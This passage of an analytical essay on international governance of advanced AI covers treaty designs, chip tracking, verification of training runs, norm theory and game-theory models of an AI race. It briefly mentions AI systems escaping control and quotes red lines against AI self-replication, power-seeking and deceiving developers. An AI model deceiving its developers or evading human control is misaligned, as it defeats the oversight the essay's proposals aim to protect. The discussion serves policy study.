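| **Certification of countries** | Civilian AI from countries with inadequate regulation | An international body that assesses national regulators | Loss of the certificate and of access to markets | The same trade restrictions |
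| **Joint laboratory** | The most advanced development anywhere else | Member states, from inside the laboratory | Depends on what members agree | Needs a ban that members enforce on others |

The halt limits how much computing a developer may use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that make up training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector at the site. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same compromise, because the science is too immature for a treaty that requires developers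 to show each system is safe.

Realists will want to know who gains from a halt, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That lead is small unless six months is enough to gain a decisive advantage. In their 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin argued that institutions can ease such worries by showing each side how much the other is gaining. The draft would leave existing models in use, so the country with more chips would keep some of its economic advantage.

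An inspectorate would be easier to accept but weaker. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that the IAEA reports to a board of 35 states, including 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology, and that the board can refer a violation to the Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself. An AI agency on this model might deal with a small country, but the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness because its council decides by consensus, so the draft encourages both powers to keep gathering their own evidence.

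Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. The international organisation they propose would check whether each country applied the agreed standards. Member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could also withhold chips from it. These penalties would give a government reason to join even if it did not care about AI risk. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would do nothing about a military project to build superintelligence.

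A joint laboratory might do most to ease worries about relative gains, because its members would jointly own the results. It resembles the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear energy. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, since members can see how a shared institution uses what they contribute. Detecting a secret rival laboratory is harder. If the joint laboratory were meant to have a monopoly, states would need much the same inspections elsewhere as they would to enforce a halt to AI development.

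### Locating and counting the chips

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification, it helps to know where a country's AI chips are, how it uses them and what the resulting systems can do. Inspectors would start with the chips, for the same reasons that chips are the easiest input to withhold from a rival.

A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. The treaty they propose would still cover any cluster of more than 16 of these chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to bring these clusters into declared facilities. They would then update a register every 90 days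 and give notice before moving chips. To find the smaller clusters, the authorities would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

The threshold is 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. Much therefore depends on finding hidden clusters. One with 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and in a year it could do roughly ten times the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3. That would be a serious violation, though probably not enough on its own to produce superintelligence with current methods.

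Realists worry most about a government that is itself hiding the chips. B can easily open a declared data centre to visitors, but proving that it has no secret one is very hard. Harack and colleagues suggest starting from B's total number of chips. If inspectors know roughly what that total is and can account for what most of the chips are doing, only the remainder, which Brundage calls "dark compute", could be in a secret project. But if B had a million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the other 10,000 could still reach the prohibited level in little more than a day.

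Older chips are the main difficulty in tracking, because many changed hands before anyone kept records. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and MIRI's draft would stop production at any plant where they could not do this. Even perfect records would not always show who was using a chip, since companies in one country can rent or operate data centres in another.

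### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to learn whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. At first they might need to be on site with continuous access to the chips. Governments will be reluctant to allow this at sites also used for military or intelligence work, which is why much of the research is about ways to check a computation without revealing its content.

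Harack and colleagues describe one such method. As B's data centre runs, special equipment or features of the chips themselves produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that commit B to a piece of data without revealing it. B later takes the data, including the code and the model, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there compare the data with the earlier commitments, so B cannot substitute a harmless version. They then test whether the training followed the rules, repeating parts of it if necessary, and A learns only the result. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) also argues that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

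Some leading chips already have features that could produce these commitments. Adding new features would take several years, and A could not be sure that B's chips had no hidden functions, because nobody can examine the full structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Equipment on the network between chips looks more promising. Manufacturers could make it in older factories that both sides can inspect, and Harack and colleagues think it might take as little as several months to design and install.

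Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet reliably verify compliance with rules about how data centres train and run AI. They thought an emergency programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense work. They expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very difficult to verify even after five years. These estimates take into account training spread across several sites and rapid progress in algorithms. They also depend on a neutral data centre that both governments would trust with their most sensitive data. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone can build one.

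### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

Algorithmic progress could make a treaty ineffective even if inspectors did everything right. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Training that would occupy 16 chips for two years would take about eight months after one year of progress and less than three months after two. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second, and before long inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

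Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of average progress. Another such jump could make small clusters dangerous before anyone changed the limits.

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. According to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence to find out what they are working on. I found no other source as optimistic about monitoring research.

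Harack and colleagues note that controlling algorithms would require monitoring the relevant people, which they consider probably infeasible. If they are right, chip inspections can delay a determined cheater for some years but not for decades.

Limits on training also miss some routes to greater capability. Recent "reasoning" models improve by using more computing power when they answer a question, after training. Developers can also modify models that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Nobody can recall the ones with open weights, so the draft limits only how much further training people may give them.

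Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that governments would need more intrusive checks to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code and doing a growing share of their research, so a treaty signed now would probably need those checks from the start.

### Standards, audits and graded penalties

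In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage proposes that the leading countries agree on minimum standards, check that everyone follows them and impose consequences for violations. This is much less restrictive than a halt, because companies could keep competing within those limits.

He looks for standards that both the United States and China have reason to want. Under these standards, humans would keep oversight of AI systems, since neither country benefits if the other loses control. The five to ten most capable projects would have strong security so that terrorists and smaller states cannot steal their models. Developers would also prevent their systems from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. One possible test is whether it costs more to extract a dangerous capability from a model than to obtain it by other means. Relative gains are less of an obstacle to these rules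 than to a halt, because the rules do not require the leader to stop.

Independent auditors would check compliance using the same kinds of chip accounting and privacy-preserving tests. Brundage thinks such checks are possible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones. While the methods mature, countries could begin with joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major releases.

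Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the violation, and everyone would know in advance what triggered each one. A violator might first lose access to new chips or cloud computing, or its suppliers might switch off its chips remotely. Tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans and full embargoes could follow. Countries that complied would get rewards, such as early access to commercial applications. Governments may resist the remote switch, because a government that fears dependence on foreigners has good reason to prefer worse chips that nobody else can turn off.

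Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten military action in the most extreme cases, such as an AI system doing dangerous research without human oversight. This comes close to MAIM, but he sees a difference because the coalition would respond to a breach of agreed standards, whereas a state that strikes preventively acts on its own fears. Agreed standards would make the threat more predictable, but they would reassure B only if it trusted whoever decided what counted as a breach.

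### What a treaty strategy depends on

A treaty can work with imperfect verification if dangerous violations are detected early enough for others to respond. How early depends on how fast a cheat could advance. Large data centres can probably already be located in time, but small clusters and secret research cannot be reliably detected. Checks on what chips are computing still need the years of work that Harack and colleagues describe.

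Governments need time to negotiate treaties. The first START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation, far longer than many forecasts allow for superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development, before they decide whether to stop it. Governments could start on this while they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Tracking chips and keeping AI data centres away from secret military sites, for example, would be useful preparation for almost any later agreement.

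The others must also be able to survive a violation and punish it. If AI advances gradually, B might gain a few months by cheating, and A could respond with sanctions or by resuming its own work, provided both expect to keep dealing with each other. If a small lead can quickly become a decisive advantage, B may need to cheat only once. MIRI's draft is meant to make a sudden breakout harder by concentrating chips where others could disable them and by allowing limits on chip production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could still move quickly with the chips it has. Dismantling the chips and the factories might make a breakout take a decade or more, but it would mean giving up much of what AI can already do.

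Even a treaty that met all these conditions would need willing governments. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. Keohane explained how states can act on a common interest, but he said much less about how governments come to believe they have one.

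## Constructivist arguments for changing norms and identities

Constructivists try to explain how governments come to believe they share an interest, and how that belief changes. If state A's wish to race while state B pauses comes partly from how the two have treated each other, an AI strategy could try to change that wish as well as control chips.

### Why anarchy has no fixed consequences

In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) disputed the realist claim that anarchy forces states into self-help, in which each looks after its own security and expects no help from others. Without a world government nothing prevents a war, but we can't tell from that alone whether two states are friends or enemies. Canada and Cuba both neighbour a far stronger United States, yet American military power means something very different to each. Wendt therefore calls self-help an institution, a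 stable set of identities and interests that states maintain by acting on it. For example, a state that treats its neighbours as threats gives them a reason to treat it as one.

Constructivists argue that how much states care about relative gains depends on how they view each other's security. Wendt describes three kinds of security system. In a competitive system, each state counts another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states are indifferent to each other's security and care mostly about absolute gains. In a cooperative system, each state feels responsible for the security of all. The United States, for example, would presumably worry less about a British lead in AI than about a Chinese one.

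Wendt developed the idea in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). Its chapter *Three cultures of anarchy* defines enemies, rivals and friends by the limits they place on violence. The last column of the table applies his definitions to the example of A and B.

| Culture | How states see each other | Limits on violence | What A mainly fears from B's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hobbesian** | Enemies | None | Conquest or destruction |
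| **Lockean** | Rivals | They may fight for advantage but do not try to destroy each other | Coercion and lost influence |
| **Kantian** | Friends | They settle disputes peacefully and help each other against outside threats | An accident |

His best-known illustration is that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The comparison only partly applies to AI. Friendship between states removes their fear of what the other would do with superintelligence, but a system that escaped the control of a state's closest ally would be just as dangerous to that state as one that escaped a rival's control.

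Wendt warned against treating constructivism as a hopeful theory, as people often do. States can share the idea that war is glorious as easily as the idea that it is a crime. They may follow a shared idea because someone forces them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think it legitimate, and only in the last case has the idea changed what they want. Enmity that states think legitimate is very hard to undo. Wendt's odd but logical conclusion was that realists should expect shared ideas to change easily, since they think these ideas matter little, while constructivists should not.

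### Could a common danger change how rivals see each other?

Wendt names four conditions that help states form a common identity: interdependence, common fate, likeness and self-restraint. Self-restraint and at least one of the others are always necessary. Likeness is unlikely to help the United States and China, because their political systems are very different. Common fate, which arises when something outside a group threatens all its members, looks more promising. Wendt's examples include ozone depletion and nuclear war. An AI system that nobody controls fits the definition unusually well, because it could act against both governments.

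But states can share a fate without noticing it, or notice it and still look out only for themselves. When an aggressor attacks two countries at once, they see the common danger immediately. If the danger is less obvious, somebody has to persuade them. Wendt gives the example of Tecumseh, who travelled through the Ohio valley in the early nineteenth century trying to convince other Native Americans that they faced the same threat from white settlers. Loss of control has mostly been one of these less obvious dangers. The Hugging Face breach made it easier to imagine, but no government would call the breach an attack on its country.

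Even governments that recognise a common danger must trust each other not to exploit their cooperation. Wendt thinks states are often good at judging this. Officials in the Bahamas do not fear an American invasion, and it would be irrational for them to plan around one. Inspections or mutual nuclear vulnerability can help trust begin, but as long as only such outside constraints hold a state back, others have to worry that it will break out when it can. One way for them to learn that a state restrains itself is to watch it keep the rules for a long time, which Wendt admits is slow.

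He also explains that states today can take chances on each other because having their cooperation exploited rarely threatens their survival. A decisive advantage in AI would remove that safety, which weakens both the constructivist and institutionalist arguments.

### How new norms spread

Wendt explains why identities can change but says less about who changes them. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink partly addressed this in 1998 with their account of the norm life cycle. A norm emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant did this for the protection of medical staff and the wounded in war after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. Once enough states have joined, the norm cascades, and other governments adopt it even without pressure at home because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well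 thought of. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern. The Seneca Falls convention demanded the vote for American women in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries to let women vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on landmines spread much faster. About 60 countries supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

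Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. For AI, which states adopt it matters much more than how many, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states. The landmine ban spread and protected people in the countries that joined, even though the United States refused to. A norm against uncontrolled superintelligence would protect nobody if the United States and China continued to develop it, even if 150 other governments accepted the norm.

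Norms also seem more likely to succeed when they are clear and specific, when campaigners can connect them to something people already accept, and when they prohibit physical harm to innocent people, especially if the cause is obvious. Campaigners against landmines used photographs of the injured, but a catastrophe from loss of control of AI has no victims to photograph, and the chain of causes from a training run to a disaster is long and disputed. Campaigners may find it easier to connect AI to existing norms, such as the rule against biological weapons or the expectation that a commander is accountable for the use of force.

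### How experts shape what states want

Governments often don't know what their interests are on a technical subject. Haas (1992) argued that this gives influence to epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise on a policy question. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Uncertain officials turn to them to interpret the problem, and may come to define the national interest in the experts' terms. If members also take posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can outlast the original uncertainty. Governments advised by the same network may adopt similar policies.

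Adler (1992) applied the idea to American arms control experts. Their ideas became the basis of the American position in negotiations with the Soviet Union, and then the starting point for the regime limiting missile defences. He also found that the community was made up of several factions, which agreed on enough to unite against their rivals.

Adler's finding matters for AI, where experts disagree a great deal. Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly share a causal story about training and unintended goals. They agree much less on Haas's point about evidence, since there is no accepted test for whether a future system would escape control. If Adler is right, they may not need complete agreement to influence governments. But they have well-funded rivals, including experts at the companies that build the systems.

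Haas acknowledged that the distribution of power still strongly affects whether states follow expert advice. One study in his collection, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters far from political controversy, and AI is now highly controversial. The evidence is also thin for such a popular idea. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that research had not moved much beyond the original volume and consisted largely of single case studies, mostly about scientists.

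### Can talk of a race start one?

People who see one another as competitors tend to act in ways that make it true. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this idea to AI, warning that describing AI development as a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it discouraged dialogue between countries and encouraged developers to neglect safety. They treated the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, as separate problems.

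Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he found it plausible that AI would at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely. But he saw little evidence that China's government was racing for such a lead, and thought that American talk of a race could give it a reason to start.

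The security dilemma can begin with nothing more than a mistaken claim. State A's officials announce that state B is racing and get a larger budget. B responds to the budget, and the officials cite its response as proof that they were right. The original mistake is hard to discover because outside observers would see the same thing if B had been racing all along.

Race rhetoric is now common at the highest level of politics. In July 2026 President Trump said that America had to be the leading AI superpower and that whoever won the race was "probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, found such language concerning given the extreme risks, and noted that President Xi had called for measures against AI risks in the same month. But rhetoric can't be the only cause of competition, because companies would compete for customers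 and armed forces would want better cyber tools whatever politicians said. The rhetoric probably matters most for what governments think they are competing for and whether they believe the competition has an end point.

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar point in criticizing "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. The post cites the reaction to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as an example of bad framing. Americans worried far more that a Chinese company was catching up than that anyone could download a powerful model. Soon afterwards, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach "medium" risk on the company's scale for autonomy, and few people noticed. The post does not oppose export controls, but argues that governments should treat particular developments,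 such as the unrestricted release of dangerous models, as threats instead of treating all progress in AI that way.

### Whose survival is at stake?

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. Somebody with standing, usually a leader or an official, declares that something valuable will not survive unless the state acts. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that it could not otherwise justify, such as secrecy or emergency spending. The theory concerns how a danger, which may be real, reaches the top of the agenda and in what form.

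Which policies seem sensible depends on what a government says is at risk. If A's government warns that B may get superintelligence first, the nation is at risk, and secrecy and speed seem sensible. If it warns that nobody can control superintelligence, humanity is at risk, and the obvious response is a limit that applies to everyone. Buzan and Wæver later called this second, larger kind of claim macrosecuritisation.

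Scientists and others have repeatedly warned of dangers to all humanity, and Nathan Sears studied why the great powers have seldom responded with the extraordinary measures they take for national security. He attributed this mainly to great-power rivalry. The powers have to agree that the danger exists and that it deserves priority over their other quarrels. When they also expect the same technology to change the balance of power, arguments about national security usually prevail over arguments about the danger to humanity. By this account AI is a very hard case, because the features that make superintelligence dangerous to everyone also make it attractive to a state that thinks it can stay in control.

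A warning about a risk to all humanity can also end up supporting a national strategy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two years later the center's director, Hendrycks, and two co-authors proposed MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage. He had not changed his mind about the danger, but most norm campaigners hope such warnings will lead to something very different.

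### Red lines, dialogues and stigma

Constructivists who want to restrain AI can draw several strategies from these ideas, such as agreeing on red lines for specific behaviours. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also proposed red lines against seeking power, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers about dangerous abilities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes another of their red lines, against substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction.

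Specific red lines fit Finnemore and Sikkink's account of successful norms, and governments can accept them without agreeing on the probability of extinction. But the lines are less clear than they look. AI already writes so much of the labs' code that it is hard to say when a system starts to improve itself without human help. Somebody also has to decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial".

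The dialogues are a strategy in themselves, because they may build an epistemic community across rival states. A Chinese official who distrusts American warnings might listen to a Chinese computer scientist who has reached the same conclusion. But governments can ignore these scientists, and a scientist who seems too close to foreigners may lose influence at home.

The campaigns grew much larger in 2025. That September, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 but left them to choose the limits. In October the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly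 supported it. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who served Presidents Obama and Biden.

A ban seems distant, but the statement may also have been meant to stigmatize building superintelligence. Companies that say they are building it now attract investors and talented staff. If saying so embarrassed their employees and alarmed their insurers, some projects would become harder to run even without a treaty. Professional training could help create this stigma because professions, as Finnemore and Sikkink observed, teach their members what to value.

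The campaigns continued in 2026. On 16 July, a Vatican-hosted assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war issued the Rome Declaration on disarming AI. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and how to respond together. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supported it in August, five months before the deadline in the Global Call. He considers most efforts so far disjointed and reactive. In the norm life cycle, norms against dangerous AI are still emerging. They have many norm entrepreneurs, but the critical states have not committed to stop anything they badly want to do.

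The norm of human control over weapons is more developed. Greminger notes that consultations led by the Netherlands and South Korea have produced declarations endorsing it for critical military technologies, and the United States and China have endorsed it for decisions to use nuclear weapons. This norm is easier to accept because it fits what armed forces already believe about command. It is also easy to satisfy formally, since a person who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as being in control. It also doesn't cover a civilian laboratory that trains a system nobody can stop.

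### Objections and possible tests

Norms may take too long to change. A norm that needed eighty years to spread would be useless against a technology that could become uncontrollable within a few, and even the landmine treaty came about five years after the international campaign began. Constructivists can reply that norms now spread faster. Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years, and they thought wars and other shocks made governments search for new ideas. Two governments could also adopt a rule without waiting for the rest of the world. Norms might change in time, but the strategy would then depend on a frightening event that happens early and does limited damage.

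Realists suspect that states accept norms only when it suits them. Most countries lost little by giving up landmines, whereas the United States, which relied on them in Korea, did not join the treaty banning them. Finnemore and Sikkink pointed out that American officials felt they had to explain this decision, which they would not have done without a norm. This shows that the officials recognised the norm, but not that it changed anything they did. For AI, Haas's argument is a better reply to realists. If officials do not know whether superintelligence would obey them, their interest in building it is unsettled, and it makes little sense to say that norms merely follow that interest. Constructivists most often cite the nuclear taboo, because nuclear weapons were plainly useful to the states that refrained from using them.

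Norms can also encourage racing. Some states buy advanced weapons more for status than for use, and leadership in AI could become something that every great power is expected to pursue. Constructivists cannot rebut this, because their own theory predicts it. Campaigners therefore cannot assume that drawing attention to AI will help.

The most serious complaint about constructivism is that it is hard to test. Wendt holds that shared ideas can produce either conflict or cooperation, so conflict is no more evidence for materialist theories than cooperation is for his own. That follows from his definitions, but it lets a careless constructivist explain any outcome afterwards by finding a suitable idea. Haas and his colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing policies before and after experts became active, and between countries with and without them. Researchers can also measure a norm separately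 from behaviour by looking at how officials justify their actions.

Some observations would count against constructivism if researchers specified them in advance. Suppose both governments came to accept that neither could control superintelligence, and each could check what the other was doing. If they kept racing exactly as before, the change in ideas would have made no difference. It would also count against the theory if many governments accepted red lines and then crossed them without offering excuses or facing any consequences.

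If Wendt's central claim is right, the United States should react differently to equally capable AI projects in friendly and hostile countries. It restricts chip exports to China and not to Britain, but realists can explain this too, because Britain is weaker and depends on American protection. A better test would be a country whose relations with Washington changed sharply while its power and AI capabilities stayed about the same. If American policy towards that country's AI projects did not change, this would be strong evidence against Wendt's theory.

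## What game theory shows about when racing pays

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Analysts can use it to work out how A and B would behave if the assumptions behind an AI strategy were true. The strategies differ on five factual premises, each of which affects a different part of the game.

1. Whether a decisive advantage is possible. This determines how much better the winner of a race does than the loser, and whether the loser gets another turn.
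2. Whether loss of control endangers everyone. This determines how likely a catastrophe is when one state races and when both do.
3. Whether outsiders can verify an agreement. This determines how sure A can be of what B is doing, and how soon it can respond.
4. How much relative gains matter to states. This determines how much A minds B's success, apart from any harm B does to it.
5. Whether state interests can change in time. If they can, the payoffs themselves may change before anyone builds superintelligence.

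### A race in numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 on average. But racing can cause a catastrophe, which leaves both with −1. The probability of catastrophe is q1 if one state races and q2 if both do.

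These payoffs are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. For example, if q1 is 0.1 and A races alone, A has a 90% chance of getting 1 and a 10% chance of getting −1, for an average of 0.8. The table shows A's average payoff for three pairs of probabilities.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma (q1 = 0.1, q2 = 0.2) | Stag hunt (q1 = 0.3, q2 = 0.4) | Restraint dominates (q1 = 0.3, q2 = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
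| **Only A races** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Only B races** | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Both race** | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| **A's best choice** | Race, whatever B does | Do the same as B | Hold back, whatever B does |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both states race and get 0.2, although they would get 0.5 if both held back. Advocates of racing usually have this game in mind, as the forum post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes before disputing that it fits. In the stag hunt, A would rather hold back with B than beat it, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag together, but who will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. When restraint dominates, A does better by holding back even if B races, because joining in would raise the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 60%.

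With these payoffs, if B holds back, A should race only if q1 is below 0.25. If B is already racing, A's best choice depends on how much danger a second racer adds. When q1 is 0.3, A should join the race if q2 is below about 0.53. If a second racer adds no danger, A should join at any level of risk short of certain catastrophe.

In a fourth case, where q1 is 0.1 and q2 is 0.5, each state wants to race only if the other holds back. Game theorists call this Chicken, and the advantage goes to whichever government first convinces the other that it will never stop racing.

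These results assume that the winner takes everything. If nuclear weapons kept the loser safe, as Fearon argues, the winner might get 0.6 and the loser 0.4. A would then do best to hold back even at the low risks in the Prisoner's Dilemma column, since racing alone would bring it only 0.44. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, the loser also gets −1. Racing is then the best response to a racing rival unless catastrophe is certain, and the case where restraint was the dominant strategy becomes a stag hunt. The threat of sabotage in MAIM instead lowers what A can expect from racing alone.

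### Adding relative gains

So far A has cared only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy discourages states from cooperating. He proposed that a state's utility, U, depends on its own payoff, V, and its rival's, W:

U = V − k(W − V)

The coefficient k measures how sensitive state A is to gaps between its payoff and B's. If k is 0, A ignores B's payoff. If k is 1, A minds falling one unit behind B as much as losing one unit of its own payoff, and values getting one unit ahead as much as gaining one.

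In the stag hunt, A gets 0.4 by racing alone and B gets −0.3, a gap of 0.7. If A gives that gap a weight of k, its utility from racing alone is 0.4 + 0.7k. This exceeds the 0.5 it gets from mutual restraint once k is above 1/7, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game in which restraint was the dominant strategy also becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma above 1/7, because A then prefers to race whether or not B does. Both states race and get −0.4 each, although only their feelings about each other's success have changed.

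So even a mild concern for relative gains can undo the effect of a 30% risk of catastrophe. The effect of a larger risk is harder to undo, because a catastrophe leaves neither state ahead of the other. If q1 were 0.4, A would want to race against a restrained B only if k exceeded 0.5, and if q1 were 0.5, k would have to exceed 1.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the original game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. The example is less reassuring, because the winner takes everything and A only slightly prefers mutual restraint to winning. Snidal also found that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors, but this offers little reassurance about AI as long as the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

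Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked states' concern for relative gains (k) to the constraints they face rather than to their character. On this view, A worries about B's gains when B could later use them against it, so a decisive advantage would itself raise k. But if the loser's payoff of 0 already includes what the winner might do to it, a high k counts that harm twice. Grieco, Powell and Snidal still disagreed in a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for states to care about gaps in gains.

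Constructivists can use the formula too. If years of dialogue reduced k from 0.2 to 0.1, the stag hunt would stop being a Prisoner's Dilemma, and A and B could hold back without either becoming generous. This only works if k falls before the race ends.

### When one victory ends the game

Institutionalists object that A and B will meet again. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If A races now, it gains 0.3 in this round (0.8 instead of 0.5) but loses 0.3 in every later round (0.2 instead of 0.5).

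Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth to A compared with the same payoff now. Mutual restraint can last if the discount factor is at least

(0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

A therefore has to value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Two countries negotiating tariffs every few years can meet this condition fairly easily.

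The calculation fails if A's victory is permanent and B can never retaliate. Racing would then give A 0.8 in every round instead of 0.5, so the more patient A is, the more attractive racing becomes. Restraint is also harder to sustain when the game might end soon. If each round has a 60% chance of being the last, the discount factor cannot exceed 0.4, however patient A is.

Victory in this sense requires more than having the best model. An article in Lawfare argues that a lasting military victory would mean permanently disabling the rival, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A government might well gain a large lead but be unwilling to do any of this, in which case the game continues and B can respond.

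*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models the end of the race. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. Acceleration improves a country's chances but imposes a cost on both, which represents catastrophe. For example, accelerating alone might raise a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, leaving its rival with 20%. The country will want to accelerate alone if 30% of the first-mover advantage is worth more than the shared cost. Otherwise the game is a stag hunt, in which each country prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

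In the RAND model, restraint is never the dominant strategy under the main assumptions, because the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once one country has accelerated, the other can't reduce the harm by holding back, so it might as well accelerate too. That assumption may be wrong for AI, since two careless projects give two chances for something to go badly wrong, and racing puts more pressure on each of them.

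In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose that being first is worth 1 more than being second, the shared loss is 0.1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If the countries must stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 0.02 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance of arrival is 50%, it must earn at least 0.2 more. A slower country seems unlikely to earn more from AI in the meantime unless others reward it for holding back.

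Retaliation makes the condition for cooperation easier to meet. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, two countries can sustain cooperation as long as each does better when both progress slowly than when both accelerate. Cooperation therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when it is most needed.

### How sure must A be that B is holding back?

In a stag hunt, A's choice depends on what it believes about B. With the payoffs in the table, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Even imperfect inspections could give A that much confidence.

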